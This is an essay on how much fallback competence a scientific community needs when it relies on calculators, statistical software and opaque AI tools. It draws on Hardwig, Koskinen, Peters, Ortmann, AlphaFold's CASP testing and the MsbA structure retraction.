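# Whether every scientist must be able to work without a tool, or only some scientists

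## What is being asked, and the two answers

Offloading means handing a tool a task that people used to do themselves. Scientists have done this often, mostly without regret. Until the 1970s, people found logarithms with a slide rule or a printed table. David Cochran's *The HP-35 Design* (2011) describes the scientific pocket calculator he designed for Hewlett-Packard, which went on sale in 1972 and gave the answer almost at once. Colleges soon began to drop their slide-rule classes. Scientists also offloaded regression, which fits a formula to data to estimate how one quantity varies with others. The economist David Meiselman recalled in 1995 that he and Milton Friedman had clear results for a joint study by 1958 but held it back until 1963, partly because checking the calculations took so long and partly because he had to estimate the regressions by hand. A laptop now does that kind of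 work in under a second. Few scientists could return to the old methods without a lot of practice, and science doesn't seem any worse for it.

The usual justification for relying on a tool is that someone could still do the work without it. That is probably true, but it leaves open who could do it and how soon. It might be the researcher named on the paper, a colleague, or an engineer at the firm that makes the software. They might be able to do it this afternoon, before the paper goes out, or only next year, after a few months with an old textbook. If it has to be the researcher, every scientist must keep the skill, but if an engineer at the software firm is enough, almost none of them need to.

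The change to machines also went less smoothly than it now appears. Longley (1967) tested regression programs on economic data and found that most gave accurate numbers only after he had altered either the data or the program. Many used methods better suited to a desk calculator than to a computer carrying about eight digits. Rounding errors could therefore spoil the answer without the user knowing, and somebody had to be able to detect them.

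Fallback competence is the ability to do a task, or check its result, without the tool that normally does it. The people in a scientific community who still have it are the community's reserve. How small the reserve can safely be depends on what its members must be able to do, and "fallback competence" covers at least five different abilities.

### Five abilities

Suppose a program fits a regression and reports how much an extra year of schooling adds to wages.

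- Redoing the task: a statistician takes the same data and works out the estimate without the program.
- Checking a result: a researcher who could not have produced the estimate tests whether it is right.
- Noticing that something looks wrong: an economist sees that, according to the output, a year of schooling halves people's wages, and stops.
- Knowing whom to ask: a doctoral student can't tell whether an odd figure is a fault or a discovery, but knows who in the department can.
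- Teaching the skill: a lecturer sets exercises from which students learn to fit a regression by hand.

People can have one of these without the others. Checking is often much easier than redoing. In a least-squares regression with a constant term, the errors left over after the fit must add up to zero and be uncorrelated with every predictor. (In symbols, Xᵀ(y − Xb) = 0, where X holds the predictors, y the outcomes and b the estimated coefficients.) Anyone who can multiply and add can test that without knowing how the program found b. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), which offers advice on using AI in mathematical work, has a checklist of similar tests: trying special cases with known answers, checking that the units match, and checking that the formula behaves properly at its limits.

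A check of this kind can still pass a bad answer. When two predictors nearly duplicate each other, the coefficients can be far off even though those sums come out very close to zero. Someone who can redo a calculation perfectly may also not know whether to believe the result. In *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions*, Beaton, Rubin and Barone (1972) reexamined the data that Longley had proposed for testing programs. A person who could only redo the arithmetic would have confirmed the numerically accurate solution, but they showed that even this solution was probably an unreasonable estimate, because errors in the data and a poor choice of model could matter more than the arithmetic.

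Noticing is harder to define, since it comes before any deliberate test. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe experienced researchers who recognise that a result is too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, and cannot fully say how they know. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, suggests that a researcher who has never analysed raw data may fail to recognise a misleading automated analysis. If so, noticing depends on having once done the task, and a community that offloads the task can't expect to keep noticing when the results are wrong.

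The slide rule is a small test of that worry. It gave the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so users had to estimate the size of every result in their heads. Calculators removed that need. According to *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), three decades of reviews in mathematics education found that calculators do no harm, and often help, when teachers deliberately maintain students' number sense. So the habit of estimating could survive the calculator, but only if someone kept teaching it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the same point about scientists who supervise AI systems, since the arrangement depends on a continuing supply of experts, and experts acquire their skill by working on hard problems themselves.

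Knowing whom to ask gets less attention than the other four, perhaps because it hardly looks like a skill. It lets a user with a doubt find the person who can settle it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for a related ability, talking competently with specialists without being able to do their work.

### The two views

The community view holds that offloading work to a tool is safe if some members of the community can still do that work without it. The best short argument for this view is that scientists already depend on each other in this way. A biologist relies on a statistician's model or a crystallographer's structure and often cannot check either. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means basing a belief on reasons that someone else has and you lack. The dependence is opaque when you also lack the expertise to check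 the other person's work. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that such dependence is reasonable, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, takes it as largely accepted that collaborative science needs this kind of trust. A rule against using anything you cannot check would forbid most present-day science, even where no new tool is involved.

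It is disputed whether a tool can take the colleague's place. Koskinen thinks trust holds only between parties who can answer for what they do, and that some AI systems are essentially opaque, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything relevant about how they reach a result. *Of opaque oracles* replies that dependence on such systems raises no new problem, and uses AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as its counterexample.

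The community view also doesn't specify how many scientists "some" means. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, distinguish three ways doctors can lose a skill: a doctor gets out of practice, new doctors never learn it, or the whole profession forgets it. On the community view, only the third is a disaster, but enough of the first two will cause it.

The individual view is that each user of a tool must be able to check its output. The best short reason for it is that the user is often the only person who will look at a particular output together with the data and the question behind it, so if the user can't check it, nobody will. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) turns this into a laboratory rule, under which whoever deploys an AI tool is fully responsible for verifying its output and may not delegate the job.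 *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation that can operate the tools of science but cannot question them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different abilities. People who say that a few specialists are enough tend to mean redoing the tool's work by hand, and it would be odd to insist that every biologist be able to invert a matrix on paper. People who say that everyone must keep the skill tend to mean checking the tool's work or noticing errors in it. Someone can hold both opinions. Some advice also fits either view. *The AI Research Assistant* recommends that "qualified humans" verify every claim independently, which doesn't settle whether the user has to be one of them.

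The two views do conflict, though, when both are applied to checking. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) writes that at the research frontier "somebody very skilled needs to check" an AI system's answer, and that readers often cannot spot the errors at a glance. If that is right, the individual view requires every user to do something that only a few can do. The community view also has a problem, because those few cannot check everything.

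Several positions lie in between. One is that everyone must be able to notice a suspicious result, but only a few need to be able to redo the work. King's view is close to this. Scientists don't have to understand every technical detail of an AI system, King argues, just as experimenters don't understand every transistor in an instrument, but they must know enough to judge whether the system suits its purpose. Another position is that everyone learns the skill once and most people then stop practising it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, allows that students who have learned the foundations can hand over mechanical work without losing conceptual understanding. It doubts that this will be as true with generative AI as it was with calculators. Calculators were reliable within a narrow range and couldn't build a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn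 to do those things. Generative AI can be used for all of this work, and it can be wrong in ways that a novice doesn't detect.

Set out by ability, the positions ask for different people:

| Ability | Community view | Everyone notices, few redo | Individual view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redoing the task | a few | a few | no one in particular |
| Checking a result | a few | a few | every user |
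| Noticing that something looks wrong | a few | every user | every user who doesn't check everything |
| Knowing whom to ask | anyone who wants help | every user | useful, not required |
| Teaching the skill | a few, if the reserve is to last | a few for redoing, more for noticing | enough to reach every new user |

### Two kinds of error

A systematic error is a fault in a tool that recurs across many uses and many users. Early HP-35 calculators, for example, gave 2 instead of 2.02 when a user took the natural logarithm of 2.02 and then applied the exponential function. Laporte (2006) puts sales at about 25,000 when the fault came to light in 1972. Any owner could have found it without knowing how the machine computed logarithms, and one discovery was enough for Hewlett-Packard to correct the design.

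A small reserve works best against faults like this. The US standards agency NIST publishes 58 datasets with certified answers, including Longley's, so that anyone can check a statistics program against them. A few people certified the answers, and every user can rely on their work. But finding a fault does not by itself protect anybody. Owners sent back only about 5,000 of those calculators for repair. Agreement between users does not help much either, because everyone with the same faulty tool gets the same wrong answer. King warns that a shared software defect can lead several laboratories to reproduce the same artefact.

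A one-off error occurs in a single use of a tool, as when a language model invents a reference in one manuscript or drops a minus sign in one derivation. Tests on other cases can't reveal it, so someone has to check that manuscript or derivation. The tendency to invent references is systematic, and specialists can measure how often it happens. But an author who knows that one reference in fifty is false still doesn't know which one. The individual view is strongest for errors of this kind.

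### What a reserve is for

Most of the argument assumes that scientists should be able to work without a tool so that they can catch errors. *The Competence Crisis* (2026), a piece of design fiction about software engineering research, treats the erosion of human oversight as a greater danger than the failure of tools. As fiction, it can only illustrate how mistakes might spread, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers who cannot work without an automated pipeline have little chance of stopping the mistakes it produces.

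A reserve may also exist so that work can continue if the tool is withdrawn. This requires enough people who can do the task without the tool to cover the urgent work. Being able to notice errors in the tool's output doesn't help when there is no output. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that the seriousness of this worry depends on how likely the tool is to fail and for how long, how urgent the task is, and what alternatives remain. They expect lost skills to matter less as tools become more reliable, but point out that a whole health system may come to rely on one AI system, so that even a rare failure would affect everyone at once.

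The remaining purpose is understanding. A finding is verified when somebody has checked it by accepted methods, and understood when people can also explain, defend and contest it. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) asks researchers both to validate what AI systems produce and to stay able to explain and defend the conclusions. A finding can be verified without being understood. Schliesser discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that an AI system can deliver an answer without mathematicians going through the process that used to teach them how the surrounding ideas fit together. Checking the answer, even perfectly, would not supply that understanding.

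### An invented field

These demands are easier to compare in an invented field of 2,000 researchers who all use the same analysis tool and together produce 10,000 results a year. Twenty of them can still do the analysis without the tool.

On the community view, this field may well be safe, since one researcher in a hundred can work without the tool. On the individual view, it is not safe unless the other 1,980 can at least check their own results, however good the twenty are. On the intermediate position, the answer would depend on whether those 1,980 can spot a strange result and bring it to one of the twenty.

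Suppose the tool mishandles missing data. Every result that relies on incomplete records is at risk, and one of the twenty might expose the fault with a single well-chosen test. If the tool instead gets just one of the 10,000 results wrong, the twenty will probably never notice. If the supplier withdraws the tool, only the twenty could continue the work, and they would have to choose which of the field's analyses to do first. The other scientists might have published sound results for years without being able to explain how the analysis reached them.

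The numbers don't show whether the twenty are spread across the field's main laboratories or all work in one building, whether their colleagues know who they are, or whether any of them teaches.

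## When trust in a specialist can replace a user's own check

In the invented field, 1,980 researchers publish results from an analysis they could not have done without the tool. The community view works only if this is reasonable. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), which started the current philosophical discussion of trust in science, gives the classic argument that it can be.

### Hardwig's argument

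Hardwig considers two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Suppose the claim is that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer treatment, does not cure cancer. A has read the studies. B hasn't, but knows that A is an authority on cancer research. Hardwig concludes that B has a good reason to believe the claim.

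B's reason for believing that laetrile doesn't work is odd because it is evidence about A, not about laetrile. It shows only that A has done the sort of inquiry that would settle the matter. The case against laetrile was just as strong before B had heard of A. If a rival expert presents evidence that laetrile does work, only A's studies count against that evidence, not B's confidence in A.

For the same reason, a chain of such appeals must end with a person who has the evidence. Hardwig allows B to believe p on the word of C, who believes it on the word of A, but only if A has the evidence. Otherwise everyone in the chain believes that someone else has examined the evidence when no one has.

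Hardwig then supposes that B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. He offers himself as an example, since he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity. He still counts B's belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. A sceptic could accept that conclusion, but it would be hard to run a laboratory while treating such beliefs as irrational.

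Hardwig thinks it can be less rational for B to read up on the subject and decide independently than to defer to A. A talented person could perhaps do without any one expert, but nobody can do without all of them, and someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs on most subjects. A biologist who distrusts a statistician's model and builds a replacement after a weekend's reading will probably have a worse model. B can still raise objections, and some may be good, but only someone with A's training can tell which. Hardwig makes an exception for objections to A's trustworthiness, so B may rationally refuse to defer if A has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

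Hardwig's main example of dependence inside science is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig how the team had done the work. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 involving charm. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the apparatus.

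So if anybody knows what that paper reports, they know it partly through other people. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

For a claim that rests on one piece of evidence, this argument requires one person who has that evidence. For the physics paper, it requires at least one person for each part of the work, and they can all be different people. It never requires a second person who could do the same part, so one of the twenty in the invented field would be enough. Most supporters of the community view would want more, since one person can die, lie or make a mistake. Hardwig himself seems to assume more. He says that bias matters less among peers because they can test each other's arguments and will discover it, which requires at least two people with the same competence.

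### Telling experts from impostors

B needs good reasons to believe that A knows the subject, but it isn't obvious how B can get them without being able to follow A's work. The best-known modern version of this problem is in Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice faces two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot judge their arguments directly and has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well each expert answers the other, whether other experts agree, what credentials and interests they have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman thought the track record might be the most useful of these, because a novice who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happens. He also pointed out that agreement among many experts adds little if they are only repeating what one of them said.

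Hardwig replies that a layperson who asks the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. To be sure that a doctor is incompetent, a patient would generally have to know what doctors know. The patient can ask other doctors, but this extends the dependence on experts, because the patient then relies on their judgment of the first doctor. A layperson may still pick a lesser expert, but even that expert's opinion will be better than the layperson's own. If the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend judgment or choose on grounds that are not really rational. Hardwig admits that finding the right expert can be excruciating in practice, but he thinks this is a separate problem from whether to defer at all.

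This reply is convincing for a patient who needs a cardiologist, since a town may have several cardiologists and the family doctor has probably heard of them. It is less convincing for a small reserve. C must be competent to assess A, and if only one person understands the analysis, nobody else can serve as C.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks experts have the same trouble judging each other. Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* sets out Millgram's argument. Each specialised field has its own jargon and its own standards for a good argument, so a well-trained specialist in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. But practical conclusions draw on several fields at once. The choice of shielding for a nuclear reactor might start from premises in particle physics, use inferences from chemistry, and end as a recommendation in nuclear engineering.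 No one can follow every step, so a fact that would defeat the argument can go unrecognised.

Nguyen accepts this picture for the sake of argument, but thinks outsiders have more evidence than Millgram allows. Some fields have what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a kind of success that anyone can recognise. If someone claims to be an expert axe-thrower, you can hand them an axe and watch them throw it. Passengers can't follow aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Theoretical physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineering has one and depends on theoretical physics, so an outsider who trusts nuclear engineering can extend that trust to theoretical physics. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this indirect calibration. Conversely, if all the fields that draw on some theory begin to fail their tests, an outsider has a reason to doubt the theory.

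Tests like these support trust in a whole field, and only indirectly in a person or a result. Planes will mostly stay up even if one fatigue calculation is wrong. Indirect calibration may therefore reveal a systematic error large enough to cause later failures, but it gives almost no protection against a one-off error. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, also notes that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes, and warns that automated tools for evaluating research are particularly prone to this misuse.

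People who work together usually know more about each other than B knows about A. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, drew on theory and on field observation of scientists. She calls dependence translucent when a scientist has the expertise to do and assess a colleague's part of the work but leaves it to the colleague, and opaque when the scientist lacks that expertise. Many relationships fall in a grey zone between the two. An example would be a chemist who could not build a colleague's statistical model but can follow it well enough to ask a difficult question about it.

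Translucent dependence harms the community much less than opaque dependence, because a scientist who could do a colleague's work still belongs to the reserve and can check that work if something seems wrong. Two laboratories may divide their work in the same way, but one may have five people who could take over the analysis while the other has one.

Scientists also depend on people outside the team. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote in 2011 of a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". Peer reviewers are the obvious example. B can trust A partly because other people would probably have caught A doing careless or dishonest work. B usually can't check the reviewers either, so some of B's trust shifts to them. Although one expert may be enough to have the evidence, the community needs several to give everyone else a good reason to believe that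 expert, since a reviewer who doesn't understand the analysis can't do much to police it.

### A tool that no specialist understands

According to Koskinen, philosophers who write about trust in science have paid little attention to instruments. By her reconstruction, most of them seem to assume that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if somebody does understand it, takes responsibility for it, and can be trusted. Trust here means more than reliance because, as the philosopher Annette Baier argued, it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. People who cross a bridge rely on the bridge but trust its engineers. On this view, dependence on an instrument is really dependence on the people who made it. The owner of an HP-35 did not need to know how it found a logarithm, because engineers at Hewlett-Packard did.

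Koskinen argues that this arrangement breaks down for tools that are essentially opaque, a term Paul Humphreys used in 2009 when writing about computer simulations. Learning how a process works can often remedy ordinary opacity, but not the essential kind. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains why machine learning models tend to be opaque in this way. Training adjusts a model's internal weights automatically, there are too many weights for anyone to monitor, and inspecting the finished model does not easily show which patterns it uses. Developers are not much better placed than users to understand how the model works.

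Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists may depend on something they cannot check only if they can trust someone to answer for it.
2. To answer for an instrument in the required way, a person must be able to grasp how it works.
3. Nobody can fully grasp how an essentially opaque AI system works.
4. So when scientists depend on such a system, there is nobody they can trust to answer for it, and their reliance on it is blind.

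If this is right, the number of suitable specialists is zero, and training more of them won't help.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When someone placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, largely regardless of what else was there. It is still not entirely clear why the patch works. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible. She also worries about value judgments. The line between two categories can have moral consequences, and somebody should be able to explain why it was drawn there.

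Her argument applies only when scientists use an opaque system's output to justify a claim. If the system only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means, she agrees that the system's opacity does no harm. She also considers whether a scientist and a tool could count as a single, extended agent, but doubts that this would restore the missing trust.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the second step. He first points out that much machine learning is not opaque. Regression models and decision trees can be inspected, and on well-structured data they often predict about as well as deep neural networks. He then argues that people can take full responsibility for an opaque system without fully understanding it, provided they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and follows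 accepted procedures.

Peters gives the example of parents, who answer for the damage a three-year-old does although they can't follow what goes on in the child's brain. He also notes that researchers don't have full access to their own thinking, so no scientist could answer for any conclusion if that required complete knowledge of the process behind it. He adds that Koskinen's view would give AI developers an excuse for their products' failures.

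The example of the child is not very persuasive, because parents who pay for a broken window are not vouching for the truth of anything the child says, and science needs that kind of vouching. The example of the researcher is better. Koskinen answers it in her published response, which Peters quotes at length, by narrowing her requirement. She doesn't ask for a complete account of a mind, only that someone be able to describe, on request, the basis of a set of classifications and explain the criteria behind individual ones. People who classify data by hand can do that, but a researcher who has run a large dataset through an opaque system cannot. She says developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for their tools, but they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility because they don't know the basis of what their tools produce.

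In *Living with Uncertainty*, a second reply from the same year, Peters compares this with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked for her reasons, she cites plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accurate diagnoses. Those are good reasons, though nobody can be certain that they actually led her to the diagnosis. Software that explains an AI system's output can offer similar reasons, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the classification. Developers can then mask those parts and see whether the system's performance falls. Peters admits that no single method of this kind is foolproof, but thinks several together can give strong support. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so some uncertainty need not destroy it.

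The strength of this comparison depends on what the software highlights. If it marks a plaque, another radiologist can look at the plaque and disagree, but if it marks a pattern that means nothing to a radiologist, there is little to discuss and Koskinen's complaint still applies. Peters is probably right about many systems now in scientific use and wrong about some of the most interesting ones, which are useful because they find patterns that people don't see.

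Under Peters's solution, users would rely on the people who can monitor and adjust an AI system. These are mostly its developers, who may work for the company that supplies it. Hardwig counted an expert's interest in the outcome as a rational ground for refusing to defer to that expert. Independent audits, which Peters also proposes, would answer this worry, provided the auditors have the necessary skill and access.

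### Testing instead of understanding

Another response to Koskinen is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. On this view, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation without finding someone who understands its mechanism, provided they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from verification and validation, checks that results hold up when conditions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

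*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the idea to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system generated it, meaning one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. Durán groups the signs of reliability into the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practices around its use, and the social processes through which researchers establish that it is reliable. None of these signs depends on showing how the algorithm computed a particular output.

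High accuracy alone is not enough, as Durán illustrates with an example. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. The network looked reliable by ordinary technical standards, but Durán argues that such a score does not show that the outputs have scientific value. Ptolemy's model of the heavens also predicted well, but it was wrong about how the planets move. Someone who checked only the score would have accepted the network, much as someone who only redid the arithmetic would have accepted the regression solution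 that Beaton and colleagues thought unreasonable.

Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque tools, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and leave out responsibility. Jakob Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* includes responsible people again, but in a different role. In his account, scientists can rely on a neural network without anyone understanding its inner workings. Whether they should depends on whether researchers have established its reliability for the use in question by empirical tests, and whether those researchers can be trusted to have done the tests properly.

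AlphaFold2 is a good case for him because its tests were unusually strict. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes a community experiment that has run every two years since 1994. Research groups predict the shapes of proteins before anyone has published them, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's predictions were often about as accurate as experiments. The assessors did not need to know how the program had produced its predictions.

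In the view that Koskinen reconstructs, the specialist at the end of the chain must know how the instrument works, and Koskinen finds nobody who could fill that role. In Ortmann's view, anyone who can run a sound test could fill it. That specialist must be able to choose cases the program has not seen and decide how close is close enough, and must have no stake in the answer. A structural biologist with no training in machine learning may be able to test the program very well, while its own developers are poorly placed to do so.

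It also changes Hardwig's argument more than it first appears to. Hardwig required the chain to end with someone who has evidence for p. For a protein they haven't tested, the assessors have no separate evidence about its shape, only evidence that the program is usually right about proteins of that kind, which is very like B's evidence about A. The chain meets Hardwig's requirement if a good record counts as evidence for the next prediction. Otherwise, scientists are relying on an authority that nobody has checked on the point at issue. Engineers routinely accept this kind of evidence, so it would be strange for scientists to reject it entirely, but it is weaker than what Hardwig had in mind.

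Reliability also has to be shown for each kind of use. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports that the 2020 round showed AlphaFold2 had largely solved the problem for single protein chains, and that the organisers have since added other kinds of problem. The program also estimates its own accuracy, more dependably in some cases than in others. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin describe a gap between estimated and observed quality. For structures made of several chains, assessors had noticed that the estimates varied even between models of very similar actual quality. So even on Ortmann's position, a biologist who accepts a high score at face value must be able to tell whether specialists have tested the score on that sort of structure.

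Many users don't seem to check even the predictions. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, as in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. There are now more than 200 million predicted structures and roughly 300,000 determined by experiment. A recent CASP round used about a hundred targets. From a sample that small, you can learn a lot about how well the program does on a type of protein, but not which of the 200 million predictions are wrong.

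A user's own check matters less when a later step is likely to catch the error. A drug company that starts with a wrong structure will probably find out in the laboratory, after wasting some money. A patient may be harmed before anyone finds the mistake. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025) that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though such systems are often very reliable.

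### When reliable answers are not enough

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. Ortmann's condition would then be easy to meet. They still think scientists should not hand everything over to AI, because one aim of science is for people to understand the world, and right answers from a machine don't achieve that by themselves.

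One proposed test for handing scientific tasks to AI has two parts. The first, human understanding, allows scientists to hand over a task only if their community can still make sense of the results, defend them and challenge them on its own, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

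Heidari and Mohseni cite Hardwig and Ortmann for the objection that scientists have always depended on what others understand. They answer that when scientists depend on a human expert, the understanding stays inside the community, with someone others can question and hold to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community lacks that understanding. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so they don't refute Ortmann, and a reader who only wants to know the shape of a protein may feel no need for more.

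They also give that reader a practical reason, which is that understanding lets a community anticipate and correct failures, including those of its tools. A system that has been accurate so far may be less accurate in a new domain, and confirming that it is still accurate requires a check that does not rely wholly on the system itself. This is a good reason to keep some independent ability, but Ortmann's testers could supply part of that ability. They could discover that a program fails on a new class of proteins without being able to explain why. Repairing the program, or predicting where it will fail, is more likely to require understanding.

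Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes. They reply that this understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding that people once needed to do it. Also, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can perform the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes.

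That reply slightly oversimplifies the history. The desk-calculator methods in the programs that Longley tested suggest that the people who wrote the tools did not always understand the arithmetic. But somebody could still find and explain the fault because enough people did understand it, which is what Heidari and Mohseni fear losing.

The proposal would allow the use of findings that nobody understands. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. A treatment that succeeds in clinical trials can go to patients at once, as verified but not yet understood. AI proofs that a computer has checked but no mathematician understands would have the same status. A paper reporting an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why it holds. If nobody can, later papers that rely on the result would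 have to say so. Funders would pay for explaining such results, starting with those that would do the most harm if they failed or that support the most other findings. In an emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the demand for understanding during the research itself, provided that the suspension is disclosed and the explanation gets priority afterwards.

Heidari and Mohseni don't say how many people must understand a finding. They adopt the philosopher Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything, so they require that understanding be spread across human members and passed on to new ones. That rules out a reserve of zero and requires more than Hardwig's minimum of one, since one person's understanding isn't spread across a group and may be lost when that person retires. They leave each discipline to choose a number between two and the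 whole field.

Heidari and Mohseni put this requirement on the community, but they also ask individual authors to understand their own methods. AI may suggest a method, but researchers should adopt it only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. Researchers should also have read and understood the core works behind their claims. New researchers should do the parts of the work that build skill without AI until they are competent. Since nobody can observe what researchers do in private, Heidari and Mohseni want reviewers and examiners to test whether authors can answer for the work without AI.

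Their standard is whether the two of them can defend the result, and their own paper shows how much help that allows. Heidari discloses that the AI system Claude added about 120 works to her original list of 18, and that the wording of the two-part test originated in Claude's suggestions. She also reports checking every citation against its source.

A few specialists might approve methods for everyone else, and the community would still be able to explain and contest the findings, so the demand on the community doesn't obviously imply the demand on authors. Heidari and Mohseni argue that researchers can verify only methods they understand, but this assumes that researchers should do the verifying themselves. They describe their recommendations for each phase of research as defaults that a field may adapt, which leaves room for a different arrangement. They also ask less of authors than the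 ability to redo the work. A biologist who uses a regression would need to know what it assumes and whether the data fit those assumptions, but could leave the matrix algebra to the program.

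## How errors made by trusted tools get noticed

A specialist can only check what reaches them. If the tool in the invented field returns a wrong estimate to a researcher who isn't one of the twenty specialists, that researcher has to notice that the number looks odd and ask someone about it. The question then has to reach one of the twenty, who has to find the fault. Whoever maintains the tool must repair it, and everyone who has already published with it must hear about the repair and redo their work. The error survives if any of these steps fails, and in the documented cases the failure usually came before or after the specialist's step.

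The record of such cases contains only errors that somebody caught and wrote about, so it can't be used to work out what share of errors come to light. Leaving out undetected errors also makes the average delay before detection look too short. Errors caught very early are missing as well. An economist who finds a mistake because the model shows schooling halving wages will fix it and rerun the model, but won't publish a paper about it. The published cases therefore probably make individual users look worse at noticing errors than they are, and the scientific community look better.

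### Cases where one outsider was enough

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that carries substances across the membrane of a bacterium. Crystallographers find such structures by firing X-rays at a crystal and using the resulting pattern of spots to work out where the atoms are. Some spots come in pairs that differ slightly in strength, and the sign of the difference helps to tell the structure from its mirror image. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that a program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of the difference. The team therefore got a mirror image of the true map of the molecule and fitted a protein of normal handedness into it.

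Jeffrey deliberately made the same mistake with two sound data sets, and the usual quality statistics hardly changed. The error is easy to see in a sharp map because the protein's spirals twist the wrong way, but the direction of the twist is very difficult to see at the coarse resolution of the first MsbA study. A user who relied on the standard statistics would have accepted the structure.

The one warning sign was that the model fitted poorly to data the team had held back as a test. Chang's group put this down to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies, which improved the score but left the structure just as wrong. Jeffrey thinks that getting a publishable score mattered more than looking carefully at how well the model fitted the map.

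Outsiders doubted Chang's protein structures from the start. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that biochemical evidence about related proteins pointed to a different arrangement. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof in September 2006, when they published a sharper structure of a related protein. Chang's group withdrew five papers, which other researchers had cited 729 times. Chang said he had not questioned the software his group had used at the time.

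This is a good case for the community view. Nobody outside the laboratory could read the program, since its source code was unavailable, but one independent structure was enough to show the error. That structure took five years to arrive. People with the right knowledge had noticed the problem almost at once but could not prove it. The group had also deposited some of its structures with only one atom for each of the protein's building blocks, which made them harder to check.

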